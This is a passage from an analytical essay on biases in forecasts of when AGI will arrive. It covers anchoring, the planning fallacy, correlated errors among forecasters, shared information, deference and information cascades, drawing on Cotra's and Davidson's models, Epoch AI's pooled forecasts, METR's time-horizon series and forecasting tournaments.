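One result suggests that anchoring could even make forecasters predict AI progress too late. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Someone who estimates several years of compounding AI growth by intuition might underestimate it in the same way. Forecasters who calculate the growth in a spreadsheet should be less prone to this error, but the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low.

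### Evidence from forecasts about AI

The most direct report of anchoring on published AI dates comes from an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI timelines named the people they deferred to. One respondent wrote that even when they seemed to have their own view, Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2050 and Kokotajlo's "5/7 years" had strongly affected it. They said they would have given those forecasts and methods less weight if they had been new to them.

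That last remark makes this look like anchoring, because the numbers influenced the respondent more than they thought the underlying reasoning deserved. But the respondent also described picking up beliefs from the people around them, which is a social effect. The dates also weren't all close to the model's 2052, since Kokotajlo's pointed to the late 2020s. And this is one person's account of their own thinking, when people are often unaware of what influences their estimates.

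In the most closely related experiment, showing people different dates didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated. If people had anchored on the date with a = 0.4, the 2026 and 2060 groups' estimates would have differed by nearly 14 years.

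The experiment tested whether a nearer threat makes people more worried or more willing to support policies such as a universal basic income. According to the abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did neither. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, and the researchers suggested that people may have found it more believable. The experiment is a weak test of anchoring because participants didn't have to compare the date with their own estimate before answering, and because the arrival of AI that could do a job is not quite the same event as the loss of that job. It still counts against the idea that any prominent date will pull people's expectations towards it.

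The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how it asked for them. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

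The examples may have acted as anchors. But the institute also changed the format of the answers, and the format itself may also have affected them, because people usually see odds like "1 in a million" used for very unlikely events. Readers proposed giving the same rare examples as percentages, or using odds with only common events, which would separate the two explanations. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, who had mostly thought about the risks before, and for superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect is so large that even a much smaller one would matter.

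No published experiment seems to have tested whether forecasters anchor on a timeline model. A good one would show forecasters a model like Cotra's with randomly chosen inputs, tell them the inputs were random, and see whether their own dates followed the model's. They would need to be told because someone who thinks a model's date is informative ought to move towards it, and sensible updating follows the same formula as anchoring. A shift of eleven years after reading Cotra's report is a bias only if the forecaster gave the report more weight than it deserved.

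### Base-rate neglect

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that they came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30, but people gave essentially the same probabilities in both cases.

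One sketch described a married man of high ability who was well liked by his colleagues, which fits both professions equally well. People put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the group contained 70 engineers or 30. When they had no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, so they knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given an uninformative description.

If people treat AGI this way, they might start at about even odds and then judge by the details of recent AI progress. They would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to reach 57% by 2050, whereas someone who started from Davidson's 11% would need a ratio of nearly 11. Base-rate neglect could therefore produce high probabilities for mid-century from quite weak evidence, which anchoring on 2052 can't do.

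A forecaster who gave full weight to Davidson's base rate and had strong evidence would also reach 57%, so that number alone doesn't show neglect. The error is obvious in the experiment because the sketch was uninformative and the proportion of engineers was known exactly. In AI forecasting, the evidence is somewhat informative and nobody knows the correct base rate. But uncertainty about the base rate doesn't justify starting at 50%. Someone who can't choose between several low base rates should start from their average, which is also low.

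### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the best-studied example of people setting aside how long similar things took. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students also gave a date for the case where everything went as badly as it could. A separate group of students predicted when they would finish coursework and everyday tasks such as fixing a bicycle:

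| Task | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished within the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Thesis, if everything went badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |
| Coursework | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37.1% |
| Everyday tasks | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 42.5% |

The averages for the thesis leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay. The predictions had some value, since students who expected to take longer usually did. But the students were too confident: on average they were 74% sure of finishing their coursework on time, about twice the share who did. *Backward planning* notes that later research has found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

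Buehler and colleagues had another group of students speak their thoughts aloud while predicting. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for the work ahead, such as which day they would start typing. Only 7% were about past projects, and nearly all of those were about projects that had gone well.

Buehler and colleagues suggest three reasons why people predict from their plans instead of their past projects. Predicting makes people look forward, so they imagine how the work will go and leave out the past. It is also hard to decide which past projects are similar enough to count. And when people remember a project that ran late, they often blame something that won't happen again. Students gave more external and temporary causes for their own delays than for a friend's.

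A model of computing costs has some of the features of a plan. It describes a route from today's systems to transformative AI, with numbers for each stage, whereas a base rate of 1/300 a year describes no route. The model also gives forecasters a reason to discount past failures. If the model is right, earlier researchers failed to build AGI because they had far too little computation, and that obstacle is disappearing. A student who blames a late essay on a broken printer makes the same kind of argument. The argument about computation might still be correct, because computation has become far cheaper, but its resemblance to the student's excuse is a reason to ask for independent evidence that computation was the main obstacle.

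Tversky and Kahneman point out that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, because they anchor on the high probability of each one. If a route to AGI has seven independent steps with a 90% chance each, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. People tend to make the opposite error when any one of several events would be enough. If there are seven independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 52%, which is higher than people tend to estimate. This bias could therefore make AI forecasts too early or too late, depending on whether AGI needs many things to go right or could come about in many ways.

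### Whether AI forecasters are like planners

Most AI forecasters are predicting somebody else's work, whereas the students were predicting their own. Buehler and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 123 other students to predict when people from an earlier study would finish a computer assignment. The people doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers expected them to take 8.5. The observers paid more attention to past performance and possible obstacles, and they overestimated the time by slightly more than the people doing the assignment had underestimated it.

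On this evidence, forecasters on Metaculus or in Samotsvety should have no particular tendency towards early dates, and might even lean towards late ones. Epoch AI's table shows the opposite of what the planning fallacy would suggest. The people building the systems are the most like planners, yet the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave one of the latest dates, 2059, and outside forecasters gave some of the earliest. The comparison is rough, because few of those researchers were working on AGI as a project of their own and the definitions differed.

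The size of the error is also a problem for the analogy. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. The pooled judgement implies a wait of 22 years, from 2023 to 2045, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives a median of about 2059, which is still near the biological anchors forecast. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House as many people's champion of planning disasters. In 1957 its planners expected to complete it early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, after roughly 2.7 times the planned wait. Even that factor gives a date in the early 2080s. A median after 2100, as in Davidson's model, would require a factor of more than 3.5. Nobody knows whether errors about weeks of student work scale up to decades of research, but the comparison suggests that ordinary overoptimism about plans could explain only part of the gap between the judgements and the outside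 view.

The usual remedy is to take the outside view, as *Planning for the planning fallacy* advises project managers to do. The essay *Planning Fallacy* also recommends this, but only for tasks that are "broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects". There is no agreed reference class for AGI, and Davidson considered all of his own comparisons weak.

Consulting the past can also mislead when past cases differ too much from the current one. In one of Buehler and colleagues' studies, students who had to connect their plans with their usual completion times were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were no more accurate. The assignment in that study took less time than the projects they remembered, so relying heavily on those memories would have led them to predict completion dates that were too late.

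Several AI forecasters, including some members of Samotsvety, had considered the outside view, but they may still have given the base rate too little weight.

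## Forecasters reading the same reports and arguments

Two forecasters can give similar dates without seeing each other's or anchoring on a number if both have read Cotra's report and followed the same benchmark results. If the report is wrong, both forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who used different material.

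### The effective number of forecasters

Averaging forecasts helps because separate errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose that n forecasts have the same error variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error variance of their average is

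σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For m independent forecasts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a way to calculate how many independent forecasts would carry the same information as a set of correlated ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 carry the information of 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts.

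| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of forecasters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many take part. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, write that an extra correlated expert usually adds "very little".

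Economists can check this against real forecasts, because they learn each year's inflation and growth soon afterwards. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American economic survey, each additional forecaster improves the average by much less than the one before. According to the review *Combining Forecasts*, forecasts are almost always positively correlated, "and often highly so".

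Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so the 0.8 above is only an illustration. The spread of the forecasts doesn't reveal the correlation either, because an error that all the forecasters share shifts every date equally and leaves the spread unchanged.

The five medians in Epoch AI's table have a standard deviation of about ten years. If their errors are independent, their average should typically be off by about five years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the same spread implies that the average is typically off by about 21 years. Someone looking only at the table can't tell which case applies.

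### The shared-information problem

Shared evidence can also bias an average. Suppose five forecasters have all read the same report, which points to 2040. Each also has some private evidence, as reliable as the report, and the five pieces of private evidence point to 2080 on average. Each forecaster reasonably gives equal weight to the report and their own evidence, so their forecasts average 2060. But someone who could see all six pieces of evidence would give the report a weight of only one sixth and forecast 2073. The average gives the report a weight of one half because all five forecasters included it.

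Forecasters who read the same reports and arguments face the shared-information problem. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) points out that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows.

Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a correction in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. They ask people for their own best estimate and for the average they expect everyone else to give. In the example, the forecasters know that the others have read the report but don't know the others' private evidence. Their best guess is that this evidence points to the same date as their own forecast, so on average they expect the others to say 2050, halfway between 2040 and 2060.

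The ten-year gap between what the forecasters say and what they expect others to say shows how strongly the report is pulling on the average. The simplest version of the correction, minimal pivoting, moves the average the same distance in the opposite direction:

corrected estimate = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess about others)

This gives 2060 + 10, or 2070, which is close to the ideal 2073. A fuller version recovers the 2040 and 2080 figures and recombines them with the right weights, but it requires an assumption about how reliable the shared and private evidence are.

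In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley found in three experiments that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the plain average. But when people estimated how often a biased coin would come up heads, Palley and Soll found that it worked best when the true figure was near a half and less well when it was near 0 or 1.

No published survey of AI timelines seems to have used the method, though it would take only one extra question. The correction could make the average date earlier or later. It would be earlier if the reports that everyone has read point to later dates than people's private evidence does.

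Averaging probabilities causes a related problem, because the result doesn't depend on whether the forecasters used the same evidence. Suppose five people each started from Davidson's 11% for 2050 and moved to 57% after looking at evidence. If each had separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would multiply five likelihood ratios of nearly 11 and be more than 99.9% sure of AGI by 2050. If all five had the same evidence, it would count only once and the probability would stay at 57%. Averaging their odds, as Epoch AI did for the judgements, gives 57% in both cases.

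*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information, so a weighted average has to give too much weight to one or too little to the other. It also notes that a plain average can work well when most of the information is shared.

If the forecasters used the same evidence, the agreement of their five forecasts is therefore no reason to become more confident. Lowering the pooled 57% takes a further argument, such as evidence that the forecasters all trusted the same report too much.

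### Links among the forecasts in Epoch AI's table

A reader of Epoch AI's review objected that Karnofsky and Cotra "influence one another heavily through conversations", and that Metaculus and Samotsvety already incorporate the other models, especially biological anchors. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" in most of the forecasts and therefore gave much more weight to full outside views such as Davidson's.

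Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast separately, without correcting for such links.

The link between Cotra and Karnofsky is the best documented. They were colleagues who often discussed her model, and he relied heavily on it. But their medians, 2040 for Cotra and 2060 for Karnofsky, are almost as far apart as any two in the table. Part of the gap exists because Karnofsky published his forecast in 2021, when Cotra's median was about 2050, but even then they differed by about ten years.

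The evidence for the other links is weaker. Samotsvety mentions Davidson's model and Laplace's rule in its published reasoning, but most of that reasoning concerns what its members themselves expect in the coming years. Metaculus pools forecasts from hundreds of people, many of whom give no reasons. Some of them had probably read Cotra's report, the best-known model at the time, but nobody has recorded how many had or how they used it.

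The AI Impacts survey is probably the most independent of the five forecasts, since an earlier round produced a similar date before Cotra wrote her report. Suppose the other four have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but only 0.4 with the survey. The effective number of independent forecasts then rises from 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch AI's staff nevertheless gave the survey the lowest weight, 0.08. They may have been right that AI researchers are poorly calibrated about timelines, but the pooled judgement relies mostly on the forecasts most closely related to one another.

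Forecasts can also overlap because one of them contains the others. One forecaster, who spent about 40 hours on the question, built an "outside view" from other people's forecasts:

| Ingredient | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her numbers | 20% |
| Davidson's model with his numbers | 20% |
| Davidson's model, using only the reference class most like TAI | 30% |
| AI Impacts survey of 2016 | 10% |
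| Kokotajlo and another person with very short timelines | 10% |
| Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety, with his probabilities halved | 10% |

This outside view made up 80% of the overall forecast. The other 20% was an inside view that also used a version of Cotra's model. Together they gave a 21% chance of TAI by 2050. Averaging this forecast with Cotra's and Davidson's would count both models twice.

The forecaster acknowledged that the surrounding community had heavily influenced both views and that the result was sensitive to the choice of forecasts and weights. Most of the forecasts were public, so many people could have used them with different weights. Using only Cotra's model would have given 47% for 2050, and using only Davidson's would have given 11%. Most of the disagreement in Epoch AI's table could arise even among forecasters who used all the same sources.

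### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Persuasion Tournament is a test of whether people who share their evidence and arguments end up agreeing. About half of its participants were superforecasters and half were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, they discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts in four stages over four months. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments, and there were prizes for good explanations.

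Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so if anything, it should have encouraged them to agree.

One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. These are the final medians, with the figures for general existential-risk experts taken from Convergence Analysis:

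| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| General existential-risk experts | 10% | 48% | 90% |

About 30 superforecasters answered, but only five AI experts did.

The superforecasters converged, but mainly with each other. On a separate question about the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of their medians fell by 38% during the tournament, while the standard deviation for the AI experts rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% for the superforecasters and rose by 207% for the AI experts. There were so few AI experts that one or two people changing their minds could explain the increases. The two groups were still far apart at the end, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

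Teams in the tournament had much the same arguments as people outside it, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. Teams cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts as reasons for expecting AGI sooner. They discussed whether the trends linking computation to performance would continue or whether AGI needed new breakthroughs. Some participants thought recent progress was impressive, and others replied that this view placed too much weight on the recent past.

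The tournament also asked superforecasters about several inputs to Cotra's model. The analysts put the median answers into the model and kept her estimates of how much computation TAI requires:

| Inputs to biological anchors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters', where available | 3% | 20% | 61% | about 2080 |

Cotra's report gives readers a common way to calculate a date, but the result also depends on their assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. Two groups can therefore accept the same model and the same computation requirement and still forecast dates almost thirty years apart.

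With superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance of TAI by 2050, almost exactly the probability they gave on the Bostrom question. They look like an exception to Epoch AI's pattern only when their judgement is compared with her published result. The close match may be partly a coincidence. The analysts warn that the model's output doesn't represent the superforecasters' views, since it depends on many parameters that the tournament didn't ask about. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35% for TAI by that year.

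The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a smaller, more intensive version, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes 22 participants with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

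Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap. The project was about risk, so it bears indirectly on dates, but it ruled out the most obvious explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides had never properly heard each other's case.

Both projects suggest that shared arguments are not enough to produce agreement. The forecasters in Epoch AI's table must also have weighed the arguments similarly, for example by accepting that earlier AI research had failed mainly because it lacked computation. But both projects recruited people with very different backgrounds, and the collaboration deliberately chose people who disagreed. Shared reading could still bring people's views closer together if they start with similar assumptions, as Cotra and Karnofsky probably did.

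### METR's time horizons as a common input

Since 2025, forecasters have shared another influential source, METR's time-horizon series. At least three of the recent forecasts described earlier extrapolate it: the *AI 2027* timelines model, the AI Futures model that followed it, and the forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. The groups behind these forecasts overlap. The AI Futures Project built both models, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

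Other work uses the series less directly. The LEAP panellists had to forecast it. Sarma and colleagues extrapolate it in their review for RAND and recommend that governments watch it as an indicator. They report that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, AI systems could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster growth of recent years continues.

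Forecasters who extrapolate the series using the same wrong doubling time will make the same error, even if they each do the calculation themselves. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 400 times longer, or 8.6 doublings. Reaching it would take five years at seven months per doubling and just under three at four months, so the shared error could be up to two years.

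In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast by only one or two months if the growth rate stays the same. It matters more that METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks as of May 2026. The best systems had already reached that length, so every forecast based on the series now has to extrapolate from the range where the measurements are weakest.

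The tasks may also differ from real work in ways that affect all the forecasts at once. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without early-2025 AI tools. The developers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Current tools are much more capable, so the result may no longer hold. But it shows that AI systems can improve on METR's tasks while slowing some skilled users down.

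Forecasters who use the same measurements can still reach different forecasts, because each chooses the required horizon and the shape of the growth. The shared measurements make their errors about the pace of progress similar, but their errors about the required horizon remain more independent, so the correlation in the formula is high but below 1.

### Whether independent methods agree

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues list expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches that have all moved towards earlier dates. They conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". In a later chapter, they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". They don't say how much this warning should weaken their earlier conclusion.

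*Combining Forecasts* lists analysing different data and using different methods as two ways to produce independent forecasts. The approaches in the RAND review use different methods, since surveying researchers is very different from calculating when computation becomes affordable, but their data overlap far more. Survey respondents and Metaculus users both saw the release of ChatGPT, and the builders of compute-based models updated their inputs using the same years of progress.

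The compute-based models are also closely related. Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's, and its 2025 update used Epoch AI's figures. Sarma and colleagues say that the field has few independent models and modellers. If several of these models shift towards earlier dates, that is therefore closer to one observation than to several independent ones.

Two other examples in the review have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues support their conclusion with an "independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence", which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. RAND also published that assessment, but different people reviewed the evidence, so it is a useful check on how RAND's researchers interpreted the evidence, though not on whether the evidence itself is misleading.

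Sarma and colleagues treat the other example, investment, more carefully. They note that the companies investing the most in AI often make the boldest predictions, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. The spending therefore does not count as separate confirmation of forecasts of early AGI, even though the companies are risking their own money.

Language models drafted most of the review, so its figures need checking against the original sources. The main ones match closely. The review gives a median date for HLMI of 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, though AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for 2022. It gives about 2033 for Metaculus in early 2026, and the saved copy of the question shows September 2032.

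Two other details in the review are less reliable. One chapter defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is the definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The AI Impacts surveys use a stricter definition. The review also repeats the finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which rested on the misread column that AI Impacts later corrected. This second mistake is an example of the problem, because a reader who finds the claim in both the 2012 paper and the 2026 review could think two sources support it, when both depend on the same error.

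The claim about direction also depends on the period. Since 2020, surveys, Metaculus and compute-based models have all moved to earlier dates. More recently they have diverged: Metaculus's date for the first general AI system moved more than two years later, while the latest AI Impacts survey gave an earlier date than the one before. Sarma and colleagues mention that some individuals moved their dates later in 2025 but consider this minor compared with the change over five years.

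Some disagreement of this kind is a good sign, because methods that share inputs and errors would tend to move together. The long shift towards earlier dates is probably a response to real progress, which every group could see. But the methods' agreement adds little evidence beyond that progress, and it gives even less support to any particular date.

Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, whose forecasts could be valuable even if they were individually less accurate. If five forecasts have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.8, adding a sixth that is equally correlated with the rest raises the effective number of independent forecasts by only about 0.01. A sixth with unrelated errors would add 0.5 even if its error variance were twice as large, provided it was given the right weight.

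## Deference, imitation and reputation among forecasters

Forecasters also learn each other's dates, and some adopt a date because they trust the person who gave it, without checking the reasoning. The biological anchors model's median was 2052, but by August 2022 Cotra's own was about 2040. People who deferred to her rather than to her model would have given dates near the model's but somewhat earlier, which is roughly what Epoch AI found a few months later. Deference could therefore explain why the dates were earlier, which anchoring on the model can't.

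### Whom forum users trusted in 2022

Sam Clarke ran the October 2022 deference survey on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its 91 respondents named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that they most often named Cotra or themselves, the latter meaning that they relied on their own view, and that each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down, or more. Giving more points to first choices than to second and third choices changed the order a little but left the same people at the top.

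Clarke also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. The "Open Philanthropy" group contains Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. These three people are among the five whom respondents named most often, and two of them supplied forecasts for Epoch AI's table. Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys got fewer mentions than Clarke expected. Epoch AI's staff gave more weight to Samotsvety and Metaculus, and less to Cotra, than Clarke's respondents did.

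Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents probably don't represent even the forums' users. The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each name. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how thoroughly they had to check someone else's view before counting it as their own.

That last problem probably makes deference look rarer than it was. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves and suspected that people like to claim an "inside view". A reader suggested that the survey shows whom people *claim* to defer to. The respondent who felt influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates thought they might have claimed an inside view when they had something closer to confusion and disagreement with other people's methods. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often defer to those named more often.

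These were mostly readers of forecasts, though, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who made the forecasts in Epoch AI's table. Some of those forecasters may have used Metaculus, but the thousands of AI researchers whom AI Impacts invited are a very different group.

### Chains of deference

Clarke had announced the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which argues that few of the people who state a timeline have formed their own view. If so, thirty people who give the same date may be repeating, at second or third hand, the views of about ten. Listeners who treat each date as a separate opinion will become too confident and may think the question is nearly settled. Groups whose members talk mostly to each other may also settle on similar dates for no good reason.

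Clarke's remedy was to ask people to say whom they defer to and how. For example, someone might say they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after thinking for half an hour and got 2030, or that they trust Cotra because she has thought about it most. A listener learns much more from either statement than from "median 2040".

However, people may not know that they are deferring. A commenter pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may believe the reasons persuaded them when they actually trusted the speaker. The speaker also chooses which reasons to give, and one who expects AI soon may leave out the best arguments against it. Clarke's definition of deference excludes adopting an argument one finds convincing, but in practice the two are hard to tell apart.

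Cotra, whom respondents named most often, later wrote that she herself defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to similar researchers there and at METR. She said they understand the conceptual arguments as deeply as she does and have far more hands-on experience with the most capable AI systems, which she didn't use regularly in her own work. That is a sensible reason to trust them, but anyone who still defers to Cotra is now relying partly on METR and Redwood, and someone who cites all three as separate sources is counting some of the same judgement more than once.

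### Information cascades

Deference can make a whole group ignore good evidence even if everyone in it reasons correctly. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an information cascade.

Suppose that AGI will arrive either soon or late, with even odds, and that forecasters announce "short" or "long" one after another. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, so a piece of evidence for "short" doubles the odds of "short". The first two forecasters both have evidence for "short", and each says "short". The third has evidence for "long" but can infer what the first two saw. The first two pieces of evidence give odds of 4:1 for "short", and the third forecaster's own evidence halves this to 2:1, so the third rationally says "short" as well.

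The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said "short" whatever their evidence was, so the third statement adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "short", as does everyone after them. Even if a thousand forecasters agree, their agreement reflects only the evidence of the first two.

The cascade can easily be wrong. Suppose forecasters go by their own evidence whenever the evidence available to them is evenly balanced. A cascade then starts as soon as one answer is two ahead, and it settles on the wrong answer one time in five. Adding more forecasters doesn't help. If a thousand people had instead tallied their private evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

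This result depends on forecasters stating only one of two answers. A stated probability reveals much more:

| Forecaster | Private evidence | Announces | Probability of "short", if everyone states one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | short | "short" | 67% |
| Second | short | "short" | 80% |
| Third | long | "short" | 67% |
| Fourth | long | "short" | 50% |

When the third forecaster says 67%, the others can see that the probability has fallen and infer that the new evidence favoured "long". No information is lost, and the fourth forecaster is right to be undecided. It helps further if forecasters state their reasons, because others can then check the evidence instead of guessing it from a number.

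The forecasts in Epoch AI's table include probabilities, and most include reasons, so a pure cascade is unlikely among people who read them in full. In conversation, people often say only that they have "short timelines", which is much closer to the two-answer case.

Probabilities also don't help readers who misunderstand what evidence they reflect. The second forecaster's 80% already includes the first forecaster's evidence. Someone who treats the 67% and the 80% as independent will multiply odds of 2:1 by 4:1 and get 8:1. If their own evidence points the other way, at 1:2, they will say 80% when the correct answer is 67%. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed testing how people defer by comparing their behaviour with a rule that multiplies one's own odds by the other person's. This rule works for the second forecaster in the example, but from the third onwards it counts early evidence more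 than once.

Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis applied the idea to AI timelines in 2024. She had found that most recent median forecasts fell within 10 to 40 years and asked whether this was partly because groups were influencing each other. For example, a survey of 2,000 British adults gave a median date for AGI in the 2030s, which respondents might have picked up from Metaculus. A survey of 1,099 Americans gave a median of only two years, perhaps because respondents had heard predictions from technology companies. Qureshi concluded that some forecasts repeat others and shouldn't count as new evidence, but that it is extremely hard to tell which ones.

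Her examples show imitation more clearly than a cascade, because people in a cascade set aside private evidence, and most members of the public have little private evidence about AGI. The two surveys also gave quite different dates, so if respondents were copying, the two groups were copying different people.

Cascades are also fragile in theory. Even a long cascade contains little evidence, so one public announcement as strong as a few private observations can reverse it. The Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI reversed direction twice between 2020 and 2022. Those swings show that the crowd was not stuck on its first answer, though either real news or a series of short-lived fashions could have produced them.

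### Rewards for agreeing and for standing out

People in a cascade follow others because they think the others know something. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes this from conformity, in which people follow a crowd because they feel uncomfortable going against it. Forecasters have a further motive to follow others if their reputation depends on what they say.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that wanting to look skilled can lead to imitation. Suppose that half of all forecasters are skilled and all see the same evidence, while the rest guess as if by coin toss. Two forecasters will then agree five times in eight. An observer who sees them agree should raise the probability that each is skilled from 50% to 60%, or lower it to 33% if they disagree. A forecaster who wants to look skilled therefore has a reason to repeat the previous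 forecast, even with evidence against it. If both forecasters turn out to be wrong, they can share the blame.

A contest with one winner rewards forecasters for differing from each other instead of imitating each other, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Imagine ten forecasters who each name a decade for AGI and split a prize among those who get it right. All ten give the 2030s a 50% chance and the 2040s 30%. If nine of them name the 2030s, the tenth can expect 5% of the prize by joining them but 30% by naming the 2040s, even though they consider that decade less likely.

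Concern for reputation seems to push some economic forecasters toward the consensus and others away from it. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont found that forecasters moved further from the consensus and became less accurate as they grew older and more established. This suggests that the younger ones stayed close to the consensus for safety. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of American growth forecasts in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They found that the consensus beat almost every individual, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it, especially in industries where publicity is worth most to an employer.

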